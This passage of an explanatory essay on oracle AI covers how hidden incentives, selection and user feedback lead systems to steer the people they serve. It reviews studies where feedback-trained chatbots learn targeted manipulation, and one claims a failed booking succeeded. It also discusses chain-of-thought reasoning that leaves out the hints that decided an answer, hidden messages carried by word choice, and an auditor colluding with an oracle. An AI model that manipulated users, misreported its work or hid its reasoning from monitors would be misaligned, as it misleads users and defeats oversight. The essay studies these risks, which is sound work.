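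An oracle's incentive to influence later questions depends on where an episode ends. A company that trains a chatbot may ask users to rate a whole conversation. If the health department asks its ten questions in one conversation, and the rating reflects all the answers, g is effectively 1 again, even if the company resets everything before the next user arrives. An episode must also stay open long enough for the graders to learn the outcome. If the department asks further questions in the meantime, the developers have to keep the grades separate, so that success on the second question does not count towards the grade for the first.

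Even then, episodic reward controls only the adjustments made during training. Developers may later choose between versions by their results in use, as with the forecasters in ten towns. If they do, a version that mentions only flu will beat one that gives the full answer by 9.05 to 6.2, even though nobody rewarded it for influencing a later question.

### How selection brought out a hidden incentive

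Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of failure in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it, and they wanted to know what could make the learner start acting on it.

One of their tests adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the learner plays each round against its own previous move.

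| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so it corresponds to the slanted answer. A learner with an episodic reward should always defect, and Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure.

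Krueger and colleagues trained learners with a policy-gradient method that gave future rewards a weight of zero, and these learners almost never came to favour cooperation. They then added population-based training as an outer loop, which regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many learners now cooperated, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent. The reward was the same, and each learner's own training still gave future rewards no weight.

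This happened even when the outer loop made its selection after every round and looked only at that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in a better position. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns an extra half point, and the outer loop copies it. But from the next round on, it suffers the effects of its own earlier defection and scores worse than the cooperators. The same soon happens to its copy, and the outer loop replaces them both with cooperators.

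A second test is closer to forecasting. The learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Such a prediction raises the learner's expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but reduces its error later. Ordinary training kept the predictions near zero, but population-based training often pushed them up.

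Leaving out the outer loop is not a complete safeguard. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, again with no weight on the future, and in 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating came mostly from rounds when it had also cooperated the round before and was already well placed. These runs had an artificial start, including one invented memory of defecting with a bad result. Without that start, the learners always learned to defect, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary system would fail.

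### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that cooperated still lost half a point, but the benefit went to whichever learner arrived next. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where up to 20% of the moves were still cooperative.

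Developers could do something similar with competing oracles by sending each of a user's questions to a randomly chosen candidate. In the health department example, both candidates would then receive the same mixture of easy and hard follow-ups, so the full answer's advantage of 0.3 on the first question would decide the comparison.

Context swapping failed in a third environment, a simple model of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The system predicted which article a reader would select and used that prediction to choose the article at the top of the page. Showing a reader an article increased that type of reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues selected between 20 versions of the system by accuracy alone. Accuracy improved faster than in training without selection, but the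 readers' interests and the mix of reader types also changed faster. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred rounds.

Rotating the systems between copies of the news service did not noticeably slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies had diverged, so predictions that were good in one were bad in another. The same could happen to oracles that serve different countries or professions.

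The news system resembles an oracle in that its developers graded it on accuracy and gave it no goal for its readers. But Krueger and colleagues built the environment so that recommendations would change the audience. Their result concerns whether a training method will exploit such an effect, and it provides little evidence of how large the effect is among real readers.

### When the users do the selecting

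Customers choosing between oracles can have the same effect as the outer loop. If the health department has two oracles, it may prefer the one whose follow-up answers are usually right and reassuring, and never discover that the other had identified the infection.

Some evidence suggests that people do choose in this way. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on chatbots, describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Among the 2,405 participants, this approval changed how people judged their own responsibility and whether they intended to repair a conflict, yet they preferred the models that gave it. Those experiments concerned personal conduct, where it is hard to say which answer is correct, and people may be less forgiving of a bad forecast that loses them money.

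Developers can compare candidate models on an identical list of questions, so that no model benefits from making its later questions easier, but they cannot make their customers compare models this way. Reward therefore stays episodic only as long as nobody chooses between models by their total success in use, which is hard for a company that competes for subscribers to ensure.

### Evidence from recommender systems

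Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a person sees, have had this problem for longer than language models. What they show today affects what people click on tomorrow. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the incentive to change users' preferences. They simulated users who chose less randomly when they had certain preferences, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

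They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one trained for long-term engagement. They also asked how much users would have valued the same content if their preferences had never changed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by the users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

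The long-term recommender pushed users strongly towards one set of preferences. It earned the most engagement, but its content would have had slightly negative value by the users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender, which corresponds to an oracle with an episodic reward, moved users in the same direction but less far. So a system can still change people even when an episodic reward removes its incentive to do so.

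The penalty in the last row depends on an estimate of how preferences would have developed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues approximated this by simulating users who received random recommendations. The penalty worked well in the simulation, though it reduced engagement somewhat. However, they chose a setting where a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they do not claim that every real platform is like this. A sensible penalty would be harder to design for an oracle, because a good answer is supposed to change what people ask next. Penalising every change would also discourage the oracle from mentioning the unfamiliar infection.

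A field experiment shows that such changes happen in real people and can last. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, with a main sample of 4,965 people. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction and raised the share following at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. Users who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change and kept following the accounts they already followed.

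Those accounts then determined part of what users saw later, even in a chronological feed. This closely resembles an answer that changes which subjects a person later asks about. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the shift benefited X's algorithm or whether the algorithm had learned to cause it. Users' party allegiance did not change, and earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the experiment could not measure.

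*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) shows how an intervention can change a system's later behavior through its training data. A short-video platform ran a campaign of "sleep reminders" to reduce late-night use, but late-night use rose by 14.75%. According to Luo, the campaign revealed a strong demand for the promoted content that routine use would not have uncovered. The recommender learned from the new data and changed what it showed, and the effect persisted for weeks after the experiment. People designed the campaign, so the algorithm did not arrange its own training data. An oracle's published answers could similarly affect its successor through training data without anyone planning it.

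A small trial may miss these effects. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that companies usually test a new recommender on a few users while everyone else keeps the old one. The old system still shapes what most people do and what data the company collects, so the trial can misjudge what will happen once everyone has the new one. Similarly, if a health department tried a new oracle on one ward, the department's records would still mostly reflect the old oracle.

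### Language models that learn from their users' approval

Chatbots look more like oracles than recommenders do, because people ask them questions and read the answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first almost always behaved well.

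One set of conversations resembles the ten-question example but has only two turns. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acts on the advice and continues talking to the chatbot. Williams and colleagues programmed the simulation so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to take that step. It had learned to influence users' actions in a way that improved its later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

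In other conversations the user rated a single reply. The model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted it to, and to agree with their political views, however extreme. An episodic reward would not have helped, because the person who read the answer also graded it. An oracle that developers grade against recorded facts gains no reward by pleasing the user. This is the largest difference between these chatbots and an accurate forecaster.

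Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. If an oracle learned to slant its answers only for the few departments that would respond with easier questions, an average over all its users might not show it either.

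Williams and colleagues also tried training over longer conversations of up to ten steps, which should have strengthened any incentive to influence later turns. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. However, the training was unstable and they concluded that their method was too weak for the task, so the result does not show that longer horizons are safe.

Their safeguards were also unreliable. Mixing in conventional safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In one task, a chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. With the filter in place, it learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

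Williams and colleagues then let one of the trained models write out its reasoning privately before replying. The model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had rewarded only the user's approval.

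## What does a justification check, and what does it leave unchecked?

The purpose of asking a model to justify its advice is to let users check its reasons before they act. Williams and colleagues' model wrote its reasons privately, so no user could check them.

If an oracle tells a government only that its dam will not hold, officials must choose between evacuating the valley and ignoring the warning. If the oracle adds that seepage at one gauge has doubled since March, engineers can check, and may find that the gauge is broken. If it also recommends opening the sluices, they may notice that this would flood a village downstream, and refuse. If the warning is correct, they have learned which gauge to watch, and will depend on the oracle a little less next time. The tool that Karnofsky described in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* has the same appeal.

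The engineers benefit because checking a reason takes less work than answering the question from scratch. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) defines a verifiable disclosure as something an AI produces that minimises the work a user must do to check independently. The paper also warns that firms competing for users may do better by offering cues of trustworthiness instead. A confident tone, for example, can reassure a reader without making the answer easier to check.

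### An argument, a record and a proof

People use "justification" to mean three different things. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, recommends a pawn move, and the player asks why.

- **An argument for the answer** might be that the opponent will otherwise win the queen. It is meant to convince the player, and need not resemble the way the computer found the move.
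- **A record of the reasoning that produced the answer** would be, as Yudkowsky points out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, with a formula's rating of the position at the end of each.
- **A proof that a machine can check** is available if the pawn move forces checkmate within, say, three moves. A simple program can then try every legal reply and confirm that none of them escapes.

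A player can use the argument or the proof to check whether the move is good. Only the record could show why the computer chose it, and no human could read the whole record. An oracle that explains itself in a few paragraphs is giving an argument, even if it phrases it as an account of its own thinking.

### True reasons for a self-fulfilling forecast

In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true. Suppose the oracle announces a 90% chance of a run and explains that depositors will read the forecast and try to withdraw their money, most of which the bank has lent out. The editors check this justification and find that all of it is true. Depositors read the paper, the bank's accounts show the loans, and a survey confirms that most customers would act on such a forecast.

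The oracle could have justified a forecast of 10% just as soundly, because that forecast would have kept depositors calm. The two forecasts would have been equally accurate, so neither justification explains why the oracle announced 90% instead of 10%.

The reason is still useful before publication, because an editor who sees that the forecast depends on the paper's own readers can decide not to print it. This safeguard fails if the oracle mentions only the loans, which are also a true reason. The editors could ask for a list of every forecast that would come true. That would expose the choice, but the list would come from the same oracle, and they would have to check whether it is complete.

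A good justification can also make a forecast more influential, since people act on forecasts they find credible. In the first fuel town, the true chance of a shortage after a forecast of p was 0.3 + 0.5p, so the only correct forecast was 60%. Suppose a convincing explanation persuades more drivers to fill their tanks, raising that chance to 0.3 + 0.6p. The only correct forecast is now 0.3/0.4, or 75%. These figures are invented, but they show that even an oracle that always reports a fixed point can cause more shortages by justifying its forecasts well.

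### True reasons chosen from a larger number

Suppose a city asks an oracle whether a new tunnel will open on time, and ten independent considerations bear on the question. Five of them each double the odds that it will, and the other five each halve the odds. A reader who starts at 50% and sees all ten stays at 50%. If the justification contains only the five favourable ones, the reader's odds go from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%. The reader can check all five and find every one true, but would be mistaken to treat them as a fair sample.

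Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a hired "clever arguer" who may say only true things but can leave some out. In his simplest example, a coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

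With five reported heads out of ten flips, the same coin gives these results for a reader who knows the speaker's rule:

| How the speaker chooses flips to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Five flips at random, all of which happened to be heads | 97% |
| Heads only, stopping after five | 81% |
| Every head and no tails | 50% |

Under the last rule, the reader can work out that the other five flips were tails. In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the point at which the arguer stops is also evidence. A reader who has just heard the fifth head and thinks more may follow should put the probability at 81%, then lower it to 50% on learning that there are no more. An oracle that always fills exactly one page gives no such signal, because it would stop at the same point however much favourable evidence remained.

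The city doesn't know how many considerations there were or how the oracle chose among them. Another commenter, Robin Hanson, said people really want to know which filters are typical in each area of life, such as among doctors or lawyers. People have centuries of experience with lawyers, but none with a new oracle.

Even readers who know the rule often fail to use it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid people to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three. Suppose a participant saw 130, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. The two missing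 numbers must be below 100, so on average they are 70, and the best estimate for all six is 110.

Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start, yet a substantial fraction simply averaged the numbers on the screen. Among those who answered consistently, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see reduced the neglect by about half, while harder arithmetic increased it. A similar reminder would be easy to add to any oracle's justifications. But somebody working through pages of technical reasons faces the same kind of difficulty as the participants given harder arithmetic and, unlike them, does not know the rule.

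A suspicious reader could assume the worst about anything a justification leaves out. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* cites an argument by economists Grossman and Milgrom that such suspicion forces firms to disclose their products' quality. The firm with the best product has a reason to prove it. Buyers then suspect any silent firm of having something worse, so the firm with the next best product proves its quality too, and so on down the ranking.

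The argument works because buyers know that every firm wants its product to look good. Similarly, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models a sender who always wants to move the receiver further in one direction, as a prosecutor wants a conviction. The sender must tell the truth but need not tell all of it. But an oracle rewarded for accuracy may push towards whichever outcome is easiest to predict, and its readers may not know which one that is, so they would not know what the worst assumption was.

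### Would two opposed oracles correct the selection?

Courts deal with selected evidence by hearing two sides. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that one of the two has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but many real problems have more.

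Hearing from two opposing sides can also leave an audience with the wrong number. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which one-fifth of the available observations have the value 9 and four-fifths have the value 4, so the correct average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and the other a low one, and the audience averages whatever it sees. If both get equal space and fill it with their best evidence, the audience sees as many 9s as 4s and arrives at 6.5, even though every observation is genuine.

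Cao and Sun's solution assigns a space to each observation before anyone knows its value. An advocate who withholds an observation cannot use its space for a better one. The first advocate then has 9s for only a fifth of its spaces and leaves the rest empty, while the other fills four-fifths of its spaces with 4s. The audience sees 20% 9s and 80% 4s, which average 5. The result holds for large collections of evidence when both advocates draw on the same kind. If they do not, the right division of space may depend on the fact the audience is trying to discover.

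A medical regulator could use this method to have two oracles argue over a fixed set of clinical trials, provided it registered the trials before the results came in. The method would not work for considerations that the oracles generate themselves, because the regulator could not register those in advance.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky divides the proposed tool into four parts, which work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for a plan, and explain the plan to the user. Nobody had yet explained how to build any of them. Since explaining is a separate job from planning, the explanation can differ from the system's actual reasons for choosing the plan. If trainers reward explanations that readers accept, the system will learn which reasons readers accept. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal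 Judges* (2026) found that even AI judges rejected fewer wrong answers when a plausible explanation came with them.

Suppose the health department's oracle blames the rise in hospital admissions on flu alone, because it learned in training that this answer leads to easier questions. When the department asks for its reasons, it cites 400 positive flu tests and the time of year. The tests are real, and the department can look up every one. But an oracle that had honestly overlooked the second infection might give exactly the same explanation.

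Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the department wants to know. Mathematicians often guess a result before they find a proof, and the proof is still valid. Likewise, the laboratory results show that many patients have flu, whatever led the oracle to mention them, but they don't show that the department can trust the oracle on questions that have no laboratory test. To judge that, the department would need to know what produced the answer.

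The department could check this by removing the flu tests from the data and asking again. If the oracle still answers "flu", the tests were not essential to its answer. If the answer changes, the tests contributed to it, but the prospect of easier questions may also have contributed. An explanation can therefore correctly identify one cause of an answer and leave out another.

### The bacon microbe and the auditor

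Muehlhauser (2012) argued in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* that the proposed oracles were either unsafe or as hard to build as a fully benevolent AI. In the comments, one reader asked whether an automatic, detailed rationale for every answer would help. Another replied that this could mean a rationale for the answer or a summary of all the reasoning behind it, and saw a problem with each.

Suppose people ask the oracle to design a synthetic microbe that makes healthy bacon. It supplies a genome and a document explaining how the microbe works and why it makes bacon so well. If the oracle is not benevolent, people might wonder what else the microbe will do. The document could be accurate throughout and still omit these other effects, because they were not part of the question. Asking about side effects would help, but a microbe can affect other organisms in an unlimited number of ways, and nobody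 could confirm that a list of them was complete.

Alternatively, the oracle could list every design it considered, its reasons for rejecting each one, and the procedure it used to generate the list. That might reveal that the oracle was searching for something other than bacon, but humans could never check so much material.

The first reader then proposed an independent auditor. The oracle would be designed to log all its reasoning, and a separate program outside its control would interpret the logs and answer people's questions about them at any level of detail. The auditor might not need to be very intelligent. The critic answered that an oracle might then follow a long chain of reasoning that looked like an honest search for bacon but ended in a microbe that takes over the world, for reasons only a superintelligence could see. An auditor intelligent enough to notice might cooperate with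 the oracle, even without exchanging messages, if each could predict what the other would do.

The proposer had several replies:

- The auditor could monitor electricity and heat. Finding a plan that also deceives the auditor requires a larger search, so it should use more energy.
- People could inspect parts of the raw logs without relying on a summary.
- An oracle would have to develop its trickery at some point, and the logs would show it doing so.
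- The oracle need not know much about how the logging works, and there could be several auditors using different methods.

Both participants said they had not thought much about the subject. The last suggestion is the strongest, because a chain of reasoning that happens to mislead one auditor may not mislead another that reads the logs differently. The energy test is much weaker. Somebody would have to know how much energy an honest search for a bacon microbe would use, and a system that had picked up misleading habits in training would need no extra search when answering. The argument about visible trickery assumes that somebody can interpret the logs well enough to recognise the trickery. For a large neural network, a complete log is mostly numbers, and people need the auditor to turn those numbers into reasons.

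An auditor has one clear advantage over the oracle's own account because it can use evidence that the oracle did not select. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), for example, an AI judge that could not compare claims with the source material struggled to tell which speaker was manipulative.

### How much more an explanation can convey

A justification in prose also lets the oracle choose from far more messages than the three that Armstrong's strictest oracle is allowed to send. Armstrong warns in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that each extra option makes it easier to pass on a secret message, though he accepts that richer answers may reduce the number of follow-up questions.

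Suppose a justification has 100 places where either of two words would do equally well. The oracle can then express the same reasons in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30, so its choice of words can carry as much information as 100 yes-or-no answers. A reader who checked only the reasons would approve every version. An oracle that chose its outputs for their effects could pick the wording most likely to alarm or reassure that reader, or use the wording to hide instructions for another program.

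Checking a justification for errors leaves its choice of emphasis unchecked, and that choice can affect what people do. Suppose a dam is failing because of poor maintenance, heavy rain and a release of water from a neighbouring country's reservoir. If the oracle is asked whether the dam is safe and answers only "no", the government evacuates the valley. If it also gives an explanation that focuses on maintenance, the government may dismiss the dam's managers as well. An explanation that focuses on the reservoir may cause a diplomatic crisis. An engineer who checked either explanation would find no error, because all three causes are real.

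A second program could rewrite the explanation, which would remove most of the oracle's hidden choices of wording but not its choice of what to emphasize. Restricting the oracle to a short list of permitted answers removes both, but it also removes the explanation.

### What a checked proof settles

For some claims, a justification is enough to show that the claim is true. If an oracle says that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check. Formal proofs make it possible to check much harder claims. A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language, where each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A program checks each line and rejects the proof if any line fails. The program can be short enough for people to inspect closely, and they don't need to trust or understand the system that found the proof.

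Proofs avoid two problems with ordinary reasons. First, ordinary reasons can leave out a fact that would weaken their conclusion, such as one that makes a tunnel less likely to open on time, but no omitted fact can overturn a valid proof while its axioms stand. Second, a forecast of a bank run can come true because people read it, whereas reading a theorem has no effect on whether it is true.

The check covers only the exact statement that the oracle proved. Yudkowsky notes that anyone can calculate what a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube will do, even though nobody can compute the shortest solution for every position. Making the moves confirms that they solve the cube, but not that they are the shortest solution. Similarly, a proof that a genome codes for a certain enzyme would not show that the microbe is harmless. To prove that, people would first have to define "harmless" in the language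 of the proof, and the checker would not catch a mistake in that definition.

A proof also does not show why the oracle presented that statement and not another. Suppose a company asks for any important result about the security of its two encryption systems, both of which have a fatal flaw. The oracle proves that the first is breakable, and the company moves all its data to the second. The checker verified the theorem correctly, but the company is no safer, and whoever can break the second system now has access to everything. The proof would be the same whether the oracle chose the theorem for that effect or simply found it first.

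People can remove most of this choice by naming the statement in advance and reading only the checker's verdict, not the proof. Arbital lists a system of this type, which would report only that a theorem has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. Its entry suggests that such a system might be safe to build, but that there is no apparent way to use it to save the world. It could still serve a less ambitious purpose, such as helping engineers check whether a program meets its specification. But the oracle can still withhold a proof it was able to find, and the engineers, who could not distinguish this from an honest failure, might abandon a sound design.

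## How well are misleading justifications caught?

Few answers can come with a formal proof. Usually the reader gets an explanation in ordinary language and has to decide whether to believe it.

### Do false explanations persuade more than false labels?

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each one, and could then change the rating. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason. Both groups received some correct and some incorrect verdicts. GPT-3, an early language model, generated the reasons by completing sentences beginning "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers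 kept the most relevant results, so the explanations were good by GPT-3's standards.

The study's regression implies these average ratings after the verdict:

| AI verdict | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Incorrect label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Incorrect label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

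The incorrect label did most of the damage by itself. It lowered belief in true headlines by about a point and raised belief in false ones by 0.7. A false explanation moved each rating another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. This was enough to reverse the order, so that people on average found the false headlines more believable than the true ones. (Danry and colleagues report larger extra effects, of 0.32 and 0.72 points, but those are interaction terms in the regression, not differences between the averages.)

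Honest explanations widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, while false explanations narrowed it by 0.50. If those effects held at any error rate, explanations would improve readers' judgment on average as long as fewer than about 30% of verdicts were wrong. A good oracle should easily meet that condition. But an average benefit does not protect readers from an oracle that has chosen one important answer for its effect, because the explanation then makes their judgment worse.

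The subject also matters. In a parallel test with 610 people who rated trivia statements, explanations did not significantly add to the effect of incorrect labels.

Danry and colleagues also looked for things that might protect readers from misleading explanations, and found that faulty logic helped a little. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. For example, "She left office on Monday" would validly support a headline about a minister's resignation even if it were a lie, whereas "Ministers often resign" would not. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid, but only by a few tenths of a point. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, an invalid explanation did not do significantly less damage than a valid one. Checking only the logic also doesn't protect a reader from a valid argument with false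 premises.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not much better protected either. With correct labels and no explanations, they rated both kinds of headline more accurately. That advantage practically disappeared when false headlines came with false explanations. When all the terms in Danry and colleagues' regression are added up, someone one standard deviation above average in claimed knowledge believed those headlines only about 0.05 points less than the average person. The researchers suggest that such people may be more susceptible to these explanations, but the regression does not clearly show that. People also rated their knowledge after reading the verdict, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel better informed. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

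### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

The people in that experiment could not question the explanation they read. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied conversations instead in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

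The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues on which they expected to argue best, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public, by 5.9 points.

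In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. At a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

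A model's persuasiveness is not evidence that it deceived people, because the researchers had told the models to persuade by giving information, and a true case can be very persuasive. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did, while others were far less accurate. Listeners could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, which is worrying for anyone who relies on justifications. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

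The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became exactly as persuasive as debaters who had spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them.

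This suggests limiting the length of justifications as a simple precaution. A reader can check three claims but not 37, and the unchecked ones still persuade. An oracle would still be persuasive under such a limit, since the restricted AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

### Does stated reasoning reveal what caused the answer?

Readers who cannot judge every claim might still be able to judge the oracle if its explanation showed what led to its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that language models cannot provide such an explanation. When asked to explain an earlier answer, a model generates new text without access to a record of the computation behind that answer. The paper cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had given them was real. ChatGPT had made the case up, but it replied that the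 case was real and named legal databases that supposedly contained it.

Newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so this text can at least influence the answer. To find out whether it mentions the real causes, researchers usually plant a cause and see whether it appears. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 openly available models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

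1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes this answer is right, and another claims to come from unauthorised access to the answer key.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Give the chain of thought from each of these cases to a second model, which judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

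The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. This share, called the faithfulness rate, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rate also varied widely by type of hint, from 79.4% for the stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

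These rates are shaky because they depend on how they are measured. A second method, which first searched for keywords and then used a panel of models to judge the remaining cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge counts only reasoning that depends on the professor's opinion. A model that mentions the professor but appears to reach the same answer independently would pass the first test and fail the second. The wording of the hints may matter too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model with less explicit hints, though the model version and the judge's criteria may also have differed.

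Young reports another result from Chen and colleagues that is closer to the problem of an oracle that learns to steer. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A model might similarly learn to exaggerate forecasts because exaggeration scores well, without ever mentioning the score in its reasoning.

Ordinary users often see only the final answer, which reveals less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%, and in 11.8% neither mentioned the hint. A person who reads only the answer therefore misses most of the available warnings. The evidence doesn't establish that models systematically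 suppress this information, which is how Young interprets a similar gap. A final answer is usually a summary, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences in it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might draw a model's attention to a consideration that then decides the answer. The reasoning would report that consideration correctly but fail the test. This is a fair objection to treating the rates as a measure of honesty, but it is less reassuring to someone supervising an oracle, who would also want to know about the hint.

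### Contradictory answers without any hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself. To rule out occasional slips, they asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if the model was far more accurate on one version than the other and the difference matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no".

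In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no", and its explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered "no" again, this time incorrectly. Its explanation was now that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so the problem only shows when the two are compared.

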